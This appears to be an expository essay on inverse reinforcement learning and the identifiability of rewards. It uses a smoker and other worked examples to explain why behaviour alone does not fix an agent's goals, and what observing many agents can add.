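# Identifying rewards from the behaviour of many agents

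## Inferring what many agents want from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what an agent wants from a record of what it does. The agent can be a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer states a goal as a numerical score, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high score. IRL instead infers the score from recorded behaviour. Economists have studied much the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice, and Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the standard models of the two fields coincide.

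A labour economist may need to infer what workers value in a job from only the offers they accepted, and a health researcher may need to infer how physicians trade risk against benefit from only their treatment decisions. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published application, from Google Maps. Engineers there fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

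Textbook treatments, including Kang's, usually assume that the whole record comes from one expert with one goal, but real records seldom do. A hundred million trips come from a great many travellers, who want different things and make different mistakes. That variety could be noise for the learner to average out, or it could provide evidence about each traveller that no single traveller's record contains.

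### A smoker who says she wants to quit

A woman smokes on most evenings and says that she wants to quit. Many smokers are in her position. According to the CDC's *Adult Smoking Cessation*, 28.8 million adults in the United States smoked in 2022; 67.7 percent of them wanted to quit and 53.3 percent tried, but only 8.8 percent succeeded. Someone who saw only her cigarette purchases would conclude that she likes smoking, while her friends would say that she has a goal and keeps failing at it. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, use the same case to warn that a model can predict such a person's behaviour well and still be wrong about what she values.

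The *environment* consists of the states she can be in (at home with a craving, at home without one), the actions open to her (smoke, refrain) and the rules by which actions change states (a cigarette ends tonight's craving and strengthens tomorrow's). It does not include her goals. Her *policy* specifies the action she takes in each state, or the probability of each action. Her *reward function* represents what she wants by assigning a value to each state or action. The *planner* is a map that takes a reward function and an environment and returns a policy. It includes all her skill, weakness of will, false beliefs and errors.

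Most of these terms follow Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They define a *decomposition* of an observed policy as a planner and a reward function that together produce it. Decomposing the smoker's policy means saying how much of her behaviour expresses a goal and how much is a mistake. An observer can watch the policy operate in the environment but cannot directly observe the planner or the reward function.

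IRL researchers usually get round this by fixing the planner in advance. The commonest choice is *Boltzmann rationality*, the assumption that an agent takes better actions exponentially more often:

P(action a in state s) ∝ exp(α · Q(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the long-run value of the action, meaning its immediate reward plus the value of what can follow from it. The parameter α measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. At α = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as α grows it approaches perfect maximisation. Kang shows that the formula follows from either of two explanations. In one, the agent always takes the best option, but influences hidden from the observer change the values from moment to moment. In the other, the agent values randomness in its own behaviour. Records of states and actions cannot show which explanation is correct.

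Suppose the smoker smokes on 88 percent of evenings and α is 1. The odds that she smokes are then about 7.3 to 1, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 2. If she is Boltzmann-rational, she therefore wants to smoke, and values smoking about 2 units more than refraining.

The same smoker could have a different planner. Evans and colleagues model temptation with *hyperbolic discounting*, in which an agent divides the value of an outcome d days away by 1 + kd, for some constant k. Suppose k is 1, and a cigarette brings 4 units of pleasure at once and 10 units of harm four days later (a short delay, to keep the arithmetic simple). Its value without discounting is −6, but in the evening it looks worth 4 − 10/5 = 2 units to her. If she chooses by the Boltzmann rule on these discounted values, she again smokes on 88 percent of evenings. When she thinks about an evening ten days away, the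 same cigarette looks worth 4/11 − 10/15, or about −0.3, so she sincerely plans to refrain.

The two accounts agree about what she does on every recorded evening but disagree about whether she wants to smoke at all. Asking her may not settle the matter, because saying "I want to quit" is also an action, and her planner affects what she says as well as what she does. She may say it to please her doctor. The hyperbolic account does have an advantage here, since it predicts the remark without further assumptions, while the Boltzmann account needs an added reward for making it. Most people would take her at her word, assuming that her statements reveal her goals better than her behaviour in the evenings does. That assumption is sensible, but they could not have learned it from her behaviour in the evenings.

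The choice of planner can reverse a conclusion even in very small examples. Evans and colleagues describe an agent who eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model that ignores temptation infers that the agent prefers doughnuts. Their model, which allows for temptation, gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café, which is only slightly better than even odds.

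### When the split matters

Either account lets a shopkeeper forecast the smoker's purchases, but the choice between them matters when someone acts on her behalf or her circumstances change. An assistant that orders her groceries should add cigarettes if the Boltzmann account is right and leave them out if the hyperbolic account is right. If a new law required smokers to order cigarettes ten days ahead, the Boltzmann account would still predict smoking on 88 percent of evenings, and the hyperbolic account on about 42 percent.

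Rohin Shah, in *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018), separates two aims. Much work in IRL aims at imitation, which at best matches human performance. Ambitious value learning aims to describe what people care about well enough for a machine to achieve it better than they do. Paul Christiano, in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, explains why the second aim depends so heavily on the planner. A perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a machine imitate her perfectly. Any improvement on the person has to come from the model of her mistakes, because it identifies which of her behaviour to correct.

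### Too little data, or the wrong kind

Econometricians have long had a way to tell when more observation would solve the problem. *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (Koopmans, 1949) splits inference into two steps. The first goes from the observations to the probability distribution behind them, and the second goes from that distribution to the quantities that describe behaviour. For the smoker, the first step goes from a list of evenings to her policy, and the second from her policy to her reward function.

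A week of observation is not enough for the first step, because seven evenings are too few to show whether she smokes on 88 percent of evenings or 75. Ten years would settle that figure but would not help with the second step, since rewards of +2 and −6 would both still fit 88 percent. A reward function is *identifiable*, under stated assumptions, if unlimited data would leave it as the only candidate. If several candidates would remain, more data of the same kind will not help, as Manski (2022) points out in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*. A stronger assumption or a different kind of data can help.

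The law about ordering ahead would produce a different kind of data that would distinguish these two accounts. It would not rule out every rival explanation, because a defender of the Boltzmann account could reply that the smoker still wants to smoke but hates filling in order forms.

Some failures to identify a reward function are harmless. Even an observer who knows that the smoker is Boltzmann-rational with α = 1 can infer from her policy only the difference in value between smoking and refraining, as Rawat and Rust show for such models in general. Adding 5 units to both values would not change her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this sort of ambiguity as unproblematic, because adding a constant to a reward function, or multiplying it by a positive number, preserves the order of preference. Ambiguity about the sign of the reward function does matter, because changing the sign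 reverses that order.

To separate the two steps, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already has complete knowledge of the policy and the environment, and prove that even then the behaviour of one agent does not determine its reward function. Christiano similarly imagines having unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and asks for any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He calls this the "easy" goal inference problem and considers it wide open.

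### Reasons to learn from many agents

The simplest reason to study many agents is that each one provides so little data. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that has to open doors. Demonstrating every type of doorknob is impractical, and when demonstrations are few, a flexible model can fit them with many different reward functions. They therefore use demonstrations of related tasks to learn in advance which reward functions are plausible.

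Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, face the same shortage of data in chatbots that adapt to individual users. A user who gives only a few opinions doesn't provide enough data to train a separate model for her. A single model for everyone fails to distinguish between people whose preferences conflict, and new users keep arriving after training has ended. They hope only for a statistical benefit, in which the learner uses what it knows about other people to fill in what it has not yet seen of a particular user.

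A more ambitious hope is that the learner will acquire a general skill of inferring goals. The alternative is a fixed list of human values, which somebody has to write, and which will fit some people badly and won't cover situations its writers did not foresee. Xu and colleagues note that people can infer the goal of an unfamiliar or even an abstract agent from one or a few examples, because they have spent years watching others do similar things. A learner with a comparable skill could serve a person whose values nobody had written down, and one proposal is to train it by having it practise on simulated users. But the skill may not generalize to people who differ from the agents in the training set.

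Observing a person pursue varied goals may also expose their biases. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. She may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, but her behaviour is equally consistent with having overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Shah and colleagues consider a person who plans in the same way across similar tasks with different goals. Whatever stays constant across those tasks could then reveal how the person plans.

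The same idea applies to many people as well as to one person's many tasks. If students with different ambitions miss their deadlines by a similar margin, a shared planning error seems a better explanation than a shared preference for lateness. Similarly, the roughly 19 million Americans who smoke and want to quit seem more likely to share a weakness than to all enjoy smoking and complaining about it. Almost everyone will find this interpretation natural, but it is less clear whether the numbers support it or whether people are relying on what they already believe about smokers.

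### What the learner gets to see

How far these hopes can succeed depends partly on the data. The most limited data record only behaviour, such as trips, purchases, or whether someone smoked on a given evening. The learner cannot infer goals from such data without an assumption about the planner.

Simulated agents offer much more, because a programmer who writes an agent also writes its reward function. The learner can therefore check its estimates against the true reward function and improve them over as many agents as the programmer generates. Shah and colleagues study a related case, where the learner is given the reward function for some tasks, uses those tasks to learn the planner, and then infers the reward function in the rest. The known goals provide information that behaviour alone does not, but the learner has to rely on the agents with known goals being similar to the people whose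 goals it must infer.

Developers of chatbots rely mostly on judgements by human raters, who look at two responses to the same request and pick the better one. Cai and colleagues set out the usual model, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, in which the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where r is the reward that the model assigns to a response. This is Boltzmann rationality with two options and α = 1. A rating is therefore behaviour too, and a planner stands between what the rater wants and what she clicks. Offer the smoker one message that urges her to throw the packet away and another that says a single cigarette will do no harm, and her choice at breakfast may differ from her choice at night. Ratings still have something in their favour: the rater means them as a report of what is better, which nobody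 means by lighting a cigarette.

From any of these data, a learner that observes many agents gets many policies, each of which can be split into goals and mistakes in many ways. Methods for combining the policies assume that the agents share something, such as the same goals, the same way of planning, or goals drawn from a common distribution. The central question is whether the possible splits are narrowed by the variety among the agents or by the assumptions about what they share.

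## Why one agent's behaviour does not determine its reward

Armstrong and Mindermann's proof concerns an observer who already knows the smoker's policy completely. They call a planner p and a reward function R *compatible* with a policy π if

p(R) = π

so a compatible pair is simply a decomposition of the policy. Behaviour can narrow down the smoker's goals only if some reward functions appear in no compatible pair.

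### Every reward function fits

Every reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove (Theorem 1) that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The proof uses the planner that returns π for every reward function, and therefore for R. This is trivial, as they say, but it does not depend on the agent, the environment or the amount of data.

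By the converse part of the theorem, any planner that can produce π does so for some reward function. Behaviour therefore rules out only planners that could never produce the observed policy, such as one under which nobody ever smokes.

Suppose the smoker has two states (with a craving, without one) and two actions (smoke, refrain), and she always smokes with a craving and never without one. There are four possible policies that always choose the same action in a given state. If each action in each state can be worth −1, 0 or 1, there are 3⁴ = 81 possible reward functions. A planner assigns one of the four policies to each reward function, so there are 4⁸¹ planners, and for any given reward function exactly a quarter of them return the policy she follows. An observer who starts by treating all planners as equally likely will therefore learn nothing about her goals from her behaviour. To learn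 anything about them, he has to favour some planners over others before observing her. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's argument that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is.

The difficulty arises even for agents much simpler than humans. In the essay *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong describes an agent whose whole program is to press one button until an outsider presses a switch, then press a second button, and go back to the first if the outsider presses the switch again. Its reward might come from pressing the first button, in which case the switch interferes with the agent. The reward might instead come from pressing the second button, in which case the switch corrects the agent, or from doing as the switch indicates.

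### Three degenerate decompositions

A decomposition is *degenerate* if it fits the behaviour perfectly but gives no sensible account of what the agent wants. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three degenerate decompositions from any policy. The table lists these three for the two-state smoker, along with a decomposition most people would find sensible (she wants never to smoke but gives in to cravings) and its negative.

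| Decomposition | Reward with a craving (smoke / refrain) | Reward without a craving (smoke / refrain) | How the planner chooses | Best policy by this reward function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Returns her actual policy, whatever the reward | All are equally good |
| Greedy planner, reward for doing what she does | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Smoke only with a craving |
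| Anti-greedy planner, negative of that reward | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Smoke only without a craving |
| Weak will, wants to quit | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | Smokes if there is a craving, otherwise takes the highest reward | Never smoke |
| Negative of weak will | 0 / −1 | 0 / −1 | Smokes if there is a craving, otherwise takes the lowest reward | Always smoke |

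On the indifferent account the smoker wants nothing, and her behaviour is a kind of reflex. On the greedy account she wants to do exactly what she does, so she never makes a mistake. On the anti-greedy account everything she does is a mistake, because she hates smoking when she has a craving and hates refraining when she has none, yet reliably does both. To construct this account, Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R). Negating both the planner and the reward function then leaves the policy unchanged, because −p(−R) = p(R) = π. The same operation turns any decomposition, including the sensible one, into its opposite.

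All five rows predict the same behaviour in both states, but an assistant trying to maximise the smoker's reward could choose any of the four possible policies, depending on which row it accepted. It would leave her alone if it accepted the greedy account, and try to reverse each of her choices if it accepted the anti-greedy one. It would hide her cigarettes if it accepted that she wants to quit, and press them on her if it accepted the negative of that account.

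### What acting on the wrong one can cost

The assistant might try to hedge between possible reward functions. The *regret* of a policy is the value it loses, under the true reward function, compared with the best policy. Whatever policy the assistant adopts, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret that any policy could incur. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, who proved it in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017).

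The proof uses a reward function R and its negative, −R, where R is the reward function with the widest gap between the best and worst policies. Under R, the best policy is worth M, the worst is worth m, and the assistant's policy is worth V, so the assistant's regret is M − V. Under −R, the worst policy becomes the best and is worth −m, while the assistant's policy is worth −V, so its regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least half of that. By Theorem 1, the smoker's behaviour cannot rule out either R or −R.

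Suppose a person craves a cigarette one evening, and either smoking is worth 1 and refraining −1, or the reverse. An assistant that hands over a cigarette loses nothing in the first case and 2 units in the second. One that tosses a coin loses 1 unit on average in either case, half the maximum loss. Over many evenings, it could alternate instead. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a similar theorem, illustrated by an agent that can do no better than move back and forth between two states, losing half the attainable value whichever state turns out to matter.

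Everitt and colleagues studied a different problem, in which a robot receives a corrupted version of its reward signal. If the robot gets a high signal for standing in the shower, that signal may be wrong and the robot should bake cakes instead, or the signal for baking cakes may be wrong. An unknown planner distorts the evidence about a person's goals in much the same way. But the bound is for the worst case, and it includes reward functions that nobody would seriously attribute to a smoker. If an assistant's designers have sensible opinions about people, those opinions will probably let it do much better.

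### Milder kinds of ambiguity

IRL researchers had long known that behaviour can fit many reward functions, but they mostly assumed a known planner. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) classify the ambiguities that remain when the agent is known to choose optimally.

Amin and Singh call some ambiguities in an agent's reward *representational*. These include the harmless choice of zero point and scale for rewards, and the constant reward function, which fits any behaviour because an agent that values all states equally may do anything. No experiment removes these ambiguities, but Amin and Singh argue that a learner may ignore constant rewards.

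The other kind is *experimental*, and arises when the learner has seen the agent in too few environments. For example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. It may value only x, or it may also value a square y on the way. Moving the walls can show which is true. In Amin and Singh's example, further mazes show that the agent goes to y instead when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. In simulations on a ten-by-ten grid, they gave one square a reward of 10 and five others a reward of 1. The best method restricted to a single maze still had a maximum error above 5.

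A learner that can design any environment needs relatively few environments. It first lets the agent choose between pairs of states, many pairs at once, and keeps the preferred state of each pair until only the best remains. It finds the worst state in a similar way. For every other state, the learner then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. These odds give the state's value on a scale from 0 to 1. For d states and an error of at most ε, the number of environments grows as log(d/ε). It is about 27 for a thousand states and an error of 0.01.

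Each step relies on the agent choosing what it values more. Someone who picks the cigarette and regrets it would mislead this learner from the first comparison.

*Potential shaping* is a less obvious ambiguity. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state, and let γ be the discount factor, by which the agent multiplies the value of a reward for each step it has to wait. Changing the reward for a move from state s to state s′ by the following rule leaves the best behaviour as it was:

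R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose γ is 0.9, and Φ is 0 with a craving and 5 without one. Losing a craving now brings the smoker a bonus of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Getting it back the next day brings a penalty of 5, which is worth 4.5 after a day's discount, so the two cancel. If she stays free of cravings for an extra day, a small penalty for that day keeps the total at zero. She may appear to care intensely about entering and leaving states, but these bonuses and penalties don't affect how she ranks her options.

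Kang's lecture note includes the theorem that, for the standard model with a fixed planner, behaviour identifies the reward function up to exactly this kind of change. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) lets rewards also depend on the state that follows an action, which adds one more ambiguity. If smoking leads to a craving tomorrow half the time, a reward of 1 in either case has the same effect on behaviour as a reward of 2 with the craving and 0 without it, because only the average reward affects behaviour.

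### When ambiguity is harmless

Skalse and colleagues propose a test for whether such an ambiguity matters. The intended use *tolerates* the ambiguity if all the reward functions that would have produced the same data imply the same thing for that use. For example, an assistant that only needs a best policy doesn't need to know which reward function is correct, provided that every candidate has the same best policy.

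Potential shaping and the averaging over next states both pass this test. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that if the data come from a Boltzmann-rational agent, every reward function that fits them ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. If the data come from an agent that always chooses optimally, the reward functions that fit agree about which policies are best but usually not about how the others rank. That would be a problem for an assistant that might be unable to follow a best policy and have to choose among the others.

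These results hold only while the environment stays the same. In the averaging example, suppose a new brand of cigarette makes tomorrow's craving certain. One candidate now gives smoking a reward of 1 and the other gives it 2. A third candidate that assigns 100 with the craving and −98 without it would also have averaged 1 before, but would now give a reward of 100. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the effects of actions have changed, the candidates can assign any average reward. Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem. If the assistant uses a factor of 0.5 where the smoker used 0.9, shaping alone makes the round trip out of a craving and back worth 4.5 − 2.5 = 2 units.

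They also depend on having the right planner. Skalse and Abate show that an assistant that needs only the best policy can safely assume a Boltzmann planner if the real planner takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. An assistant that needs the whole ranking can safely make that assumption only if the real planner is Boltzmann, though it may have the wrong value of α. The smoker with hyperbolic discounting meets neither condition, because on 88 percent of evenings she takes an action worth −6. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the assumption somewhat by studying agents that choose badly at first because they are still learning, and gives guarantees for some methods and impossibility results for others. But it still assumes that the agent's mistakes die away or that its behaviour settles into the Boltzmann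 pattern, and neither may be true of a smoker.

When the planner is unknown, the candidate rewards can differ completely in which policy they support, even in the environment where the observer watched the agent. In the smoker's case, the five decompositions of her policy together support all four possible policies in that environment.

### Choosing the simplest decomposition

When many hypotheses fit the same data, scientists commonly prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is an argument that this preference does not eliminate the degenerate decompositions, even though they look contrived.

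They measure an object's simplicity by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. A string of a million nines has low complexity because a short program can print it. A million random digits have high complexity because the program has to contain more or less the whole string.

Any program for a compatible pair can be turned into a program for the policy by adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. A program for the policy can also easily be turned into a program for any of the degenerate pairs. For the greedy pair, this takes two added instructions, "give a reward of 1 for the action that the policy takes, and 0 for any other" and "take the action with the highest reward". The degenerate pairs are therefore only slightly more complex than the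 policy, and close to the simplest that any compatible pair could be.

How much "slightly" amounts to depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* if converting any pair into one of the degenerate pairs, or into its own negative, adds at most c to the length of the shortest program. They prove two propositions for such languages:

- **Proposition 7.** The three degenerate pairs are within c of the lowest complexity of any pair compatible with the policy.
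- **Proposition 8.** If (p, R) is compatible with the policy, so is (−p, −R), and their complexities differ by at most c.

Proposition 7 holds because converting the simplest compatible pair into a degenerate one adds, by definition, at most c bits. If the simplest pair needs a million bits and c is 100, each degenerate pair needs at most 1,000,100. Proposition 8 holds because negating a pair twice restores it, so neither the pair nor its negation can be more than c bits longer than the other.

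None of this yet shows that a learner with a preference for simplicity would choose badly. The sensible decomposition might be the simplest, with the degenerate ones only slightly more complex. The usual simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit of complexity, so if the sensible decomposition were only 20 bits simpler than the next simplest, it would be about a million times as probable.

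To close this gap, Armstrong and Mindermann must also show that the sensible decomposition is considerably more complex than the simplest one. They conjecture this but have not proved it. A proof would need a formal definition of "sensible", and they think finding one would come close to solving the whole problem.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue for the conjecture mainly by pointing to how much detail a sensible decomposition must contain. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would have to include the size of every such bias in every situation. The degenerate decompositions need none of this detail, since the person has no biases under the greedy one and is equally wrong everywhere under the anti-greedy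 one. Armstrong and Mindermann add that judgements about what counts as a bias vary between cultures, and even within one person over time, so the policy alone can hardly determine them. They also note that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple recipe without finding one.

### Objections to the simplicity argument

**The sensible decomposition could still be the simplest.** A short program can sometimes produce a large amount of detail. For example, the short rule "She discounts hyperbolically, with k = 1", together with the smoker's rewards, determines both what she does each evening and how large a mistake she makes. If human behaviour as a whole had a short explanation like this, the shortest program for the policy would already contain the sensible planner and reward function. The degenerate pairs would then be that program with something added, so a search in order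 of length would find the sensible pair first. Propositions 7 and 8 are consistent with this possibility.

Whether the conjecture is true depends on how brains work. If one part of the brain held goals and another pursued them, the simplest description of behaviour might well reflect that division. It seems more likely that the shortest description would concern neurons and their connections, and that no part of it would correspond neatly to a reward function. Separating the reward from the way it is pursued would then require information that the behaviour does not supply. This argument supports the conjecture but does not prove it.

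Proposition 8 poses a problem even if the conjecture is false. The sensible decomposition and its negative differ only by a pair of minus signs. Which is shorter can depend on whether the programming language has a shorter command for "choose the largest" or for "choose the smallest". The length of a command should not decide whether we infer that the smoker wants to quit.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that the result depends on the language used to measure complexity. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the sensible decomposition and every other decomposition takes a very long program. For any two languages, the complexity of an object differs by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be as large as one likes, depending on the languages. How to define a reasonable language is an old unsolved problem. Still, a designer who picked a language because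 it made the sensible decomposition short would already need to know which decomposition was sensible.

A reviewer for the 2018 NeurIPS conference asked for an upper bound on the constant in the draft of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper. The constant had to satisfy several inequalities at once and might be large, and the number of pairs that count as "among the simplest" grows exponentially with it. The revised paper argues that each conversion is a short piece of code but gives no figure. The same reviewer objected that the draft assumed without argument that the sensible decomposition was complex. The reviewer found the reply convincing and raised the score, but still saw little new in the regret bound after the work of Everitt and colleagues. Another reviewer complained that the paper made strong claims about people without any human data, and that existing IRL methods perform well enough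 despite the ambiguity. The second point is fair if the aim is to imitate someone, but not if an assistant has to recognise that person's mistakes.

**Three other ways of measuring or limiting complexity also fail to exclude every degenerate pair.** A measure that also counts computing time would not exclude the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. It would penalise the greedy pair for consulting the policy once for every available action, unless the planner is allowed to read the reward function's program, find the policy in it, and run the policy directly. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward function alone, does not help, since each degenerate pair has one part that is almost empty. Requiring the two parts to be equally complex would exclude these three pairs, but not a mixture that uses the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy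 pair in others.

**The argument may prove too much.** A physical theory also combines two parts, laws and initial conditions, and it has degenerate versions, such as an empty universe plus a law that everything that has ever happened then happens. Physicists seem to rule these out by preferring simpler theories, so perhaps people who study human goals can do the same.

In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong compares general relativity with a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. Simplicity favours the theory without the angels, but an engineer could use either, because their predictions are identical. Two accounts of a person's goals can also make identical predictions, but which one an assistant adopts matters a great deal. A commenter describes a man who drinks coffee and does not take heroin. Perhaps he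 would rather drink less coffee but cannot wake up without it. Or perhaps he would love heroin, and is making a mistake by not trying it, which a helpful machine should correct.

Armstrong's reply is not quite complete, because physicists also want to know what would have happened if things had been different, and a law that merely lists events doesn't cover that. They do need the right division into laws and initial conditions, and simplicity seems to help them find it. But they can often test a claim about what would happen under certain conditions by creating those conditions. In Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, such tests would add nothing, since the policy already specifies what the person would do in any state. The remaining dispute is about whether she would be better off doing something else.

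**A real planner has to work in more than one situation.** The indifferent planner seems illegitimate because it ignores its input. A person's way of deciding should carry over to new environments and produce different behaviour if her goals change.

Observing the smoker in new environments is not enough to determine her reward function. Suppose a planner takes a reward function and an environment as inputs and returns behaviour. We can define a planner that returns whatever the smoker was observed to do in each environment, regardless of the reward function. Paired with any reward function, this planner fits every experiment that anyone could run on her. Amin and Singh's method avoids this problem only because it assumes that the agent chooses optimally.

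Requiring behaviour to change with the reward function is more promising. This excludes the indifferent planner, but not the greedy or anti-greedy planner, since both respond to rewards. We also can't check the requirement by observing the smoker alone. If she has one reward function throughout, her behaviour shows only what her planner does with that one. We have to assume what it would do with others, unless we can treat people with other goals as planning the same way she does.

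## What observing many agents adds in principle

Other people can show what the smoker's planner does with other reward functions only if they want different things and decide the same way she does. Behaviour alone does not show whether a group meets both conditions, even when the choice is very simple.

### Three people and a cake

Every evening Anna, Ben and Carla each choose between a slice of cake and a bowl of fruit. An observer with years of records knows that Anna takes the cake 88 percent of the time, Ben 73 percent and Carla 27 percent. The natural logarithms of these odds are about 2, 1 and −1. Suppose that each person follows the Boltzmann rule with a personal reliability α, and values cake u units more than fruit. Then, for each person,

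log-odds of choosing cake = α · u

The records give three products of six unknown numbers. The table shows four possible sets of values for those numbers. A negative α means that a person usually picks the option she values less.

| Reading | Value of cake over fruit, u (Anna / Ben / Carla) | Reliability, α (Anna / Ben / Carla) | What an assistant should serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different tastes, equal reliability | 2 / 1 / −1 | 1 / 1 / 1 | Cake, cake, fruit |
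| Different tastes, all signs reversed | −2 / −1 / 1 | −1 / −1 / −1 | Fruit, fruit, cake |
| One taste, different reliability | 1 / 1 / 1 | 2 / 1 / −1 | Cake for everyone |
| One taste, all signs reversed | −1 / −1 / −1 | −2 / −1 / 1 | Fruit for everyone |

All four rows reproduce the percentages exactly. If tastes differ and everyone is reliable, Carla prefers fruit. If all three people like cake, she wants it as much as Anna does and systematically picks the wrong dish.

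Most people would say that tastes differ. But if the choice were between going to the gym and staying on the sofa, with the same percentages, many would say that Carla wants to be fit as much as Anna does but is worse at getting herself out of the house. Since the percentages are the same, the difference in interpretation must come from what people already believe about cake and exercise.

Psychologists face this problem when they use fitted models to compare people. *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models* (Van Maanen and Miletić, 2020) discusses experiments in which participants earn points through repeated choices. The usual model has a reliability parameter like α and can also include a weight for how much each participant cares about a point, but choices determine only a combination of the two. Researchers who fix the weight at 1 for everyone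 will conclude that participants differ in reliability, while those who fix the reliability will conclude from the same data that participants differ in how much they care.

To illustrate the danger, van Maanen and Miletić simulated 20 participants who each tried to detect a signal in noise over 200 trials. They made an outside factor influence how strong an impression each participant needed before reporting a signal. The conventional analysis, which fixes the amount of noise, recovered that relationship. When they fixed the strength of the signal instead, the factor seemed related mainly to the amount of noise. Some features of a planner avoid this problem. In the model of repeated choices, the data determine the learning rate (how fast participants revise their estimates after feedback) whichever parameter the researcher fixes.

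Recording more kinds of choice can also help. Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, explains that in standard models of travel choice, the amount a traveller would pay to save time is a ratio of her valuations, so a factor that multiplies all of them equally cancels out. The same holds for desserts. Suppose the figures so far are for free cake, and that each dollar added to the price lowers Anna's log-odds by 1 and Ben's and Carla's by 0.5. Anna and Ben both become indifferent at 2 dollars, so they value cake equally in money terms. Carla would have to be paid 2 dollars to become indifferent.

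If Carla wants cake but errs, and one negative α covers all her choices, she must also like losing money, since higher prices make her buy less. Anyone who assumes that people dislike paying can therefore reject this reading. Hess describes a form of the standard model in which the researcher makes such an assumption by fixing the value of an extra unit of cost at −1. Although this is very safe, it is still an assumption about what people want, and it does not exclude a planner that errs about cake but not about money.

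### Agents who share nothing, or only a goal

Now let N agents follow policies π₁, …, π_N in the same environment. The results below for N agents follow directly from the definitions that Armstrong and Mindermann use for one agent, but are not theorems from their paper.

If the agents share nothing, a joint explanation consists of N planners and N reward functions with p_i(R_i) = π_i for every agent i. Each condition concerns only one agent, so a joint explanation can combine any decomposition of π₁ with any decomposition of π₂, and so on. If an observer considered only the five decompositions in the smoker's table, two such smokers would have 25 joint explanations and ten would have nearly ten million, but each smoker would still have the same five decompositions. Any reward function fits any one agent, so any list of N reward functions fits all N agents.

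Interaction between the agents does not help identify their rewards. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) deals with players whose actions affect one another, and each player's reward still lies in its own *feasible reward set*, the set of all reward functions consistent with that player's behaviour under a stated assumption about the planner.

The *shared-reward assumption* is that all the agents want the same thing and differ in circumstances, skill or bias. Without limits on their planners, this assumption doesn't help identify the reward either. Any shared reward function R is compatible with the observed behaviour if each agent has its own indifferent planner. So Anna, Ben and Carla might all want cake, all want fruit or all want to go hungry.

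This is consistent with a theorem by Skalse and colleagues. They prove that two sources of data together leave less ambiguity about a reward function than either does alone, provided that each can distinguish some reward functions that the other cannot. Two agents with the same goal and different planners could be such sources, but the theorem assumes that each source is a known function of the reward, which for an agent means that its planner is known. If the planners are unknown and unrestricted, neither agent's behaviour distinguishes any reward function from any other, so combining the two does not reduce the ambiguity.

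A known limit on how badly the agents plan narrows down the possible rewards. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, give the example of racing drivers as experts, from professionals to newcomers. The paper assumes that the observer knows which expert is optimal and has an upper bound on how much value each of the others loses. In the simplest case, the optimal expert takes one action where another expert takes a different one. The optimal expert's choice implies that the first action is worth at least as much as the second. If the other expert loses at most 0.2, the first action is worth at most 0.2 more than the second.

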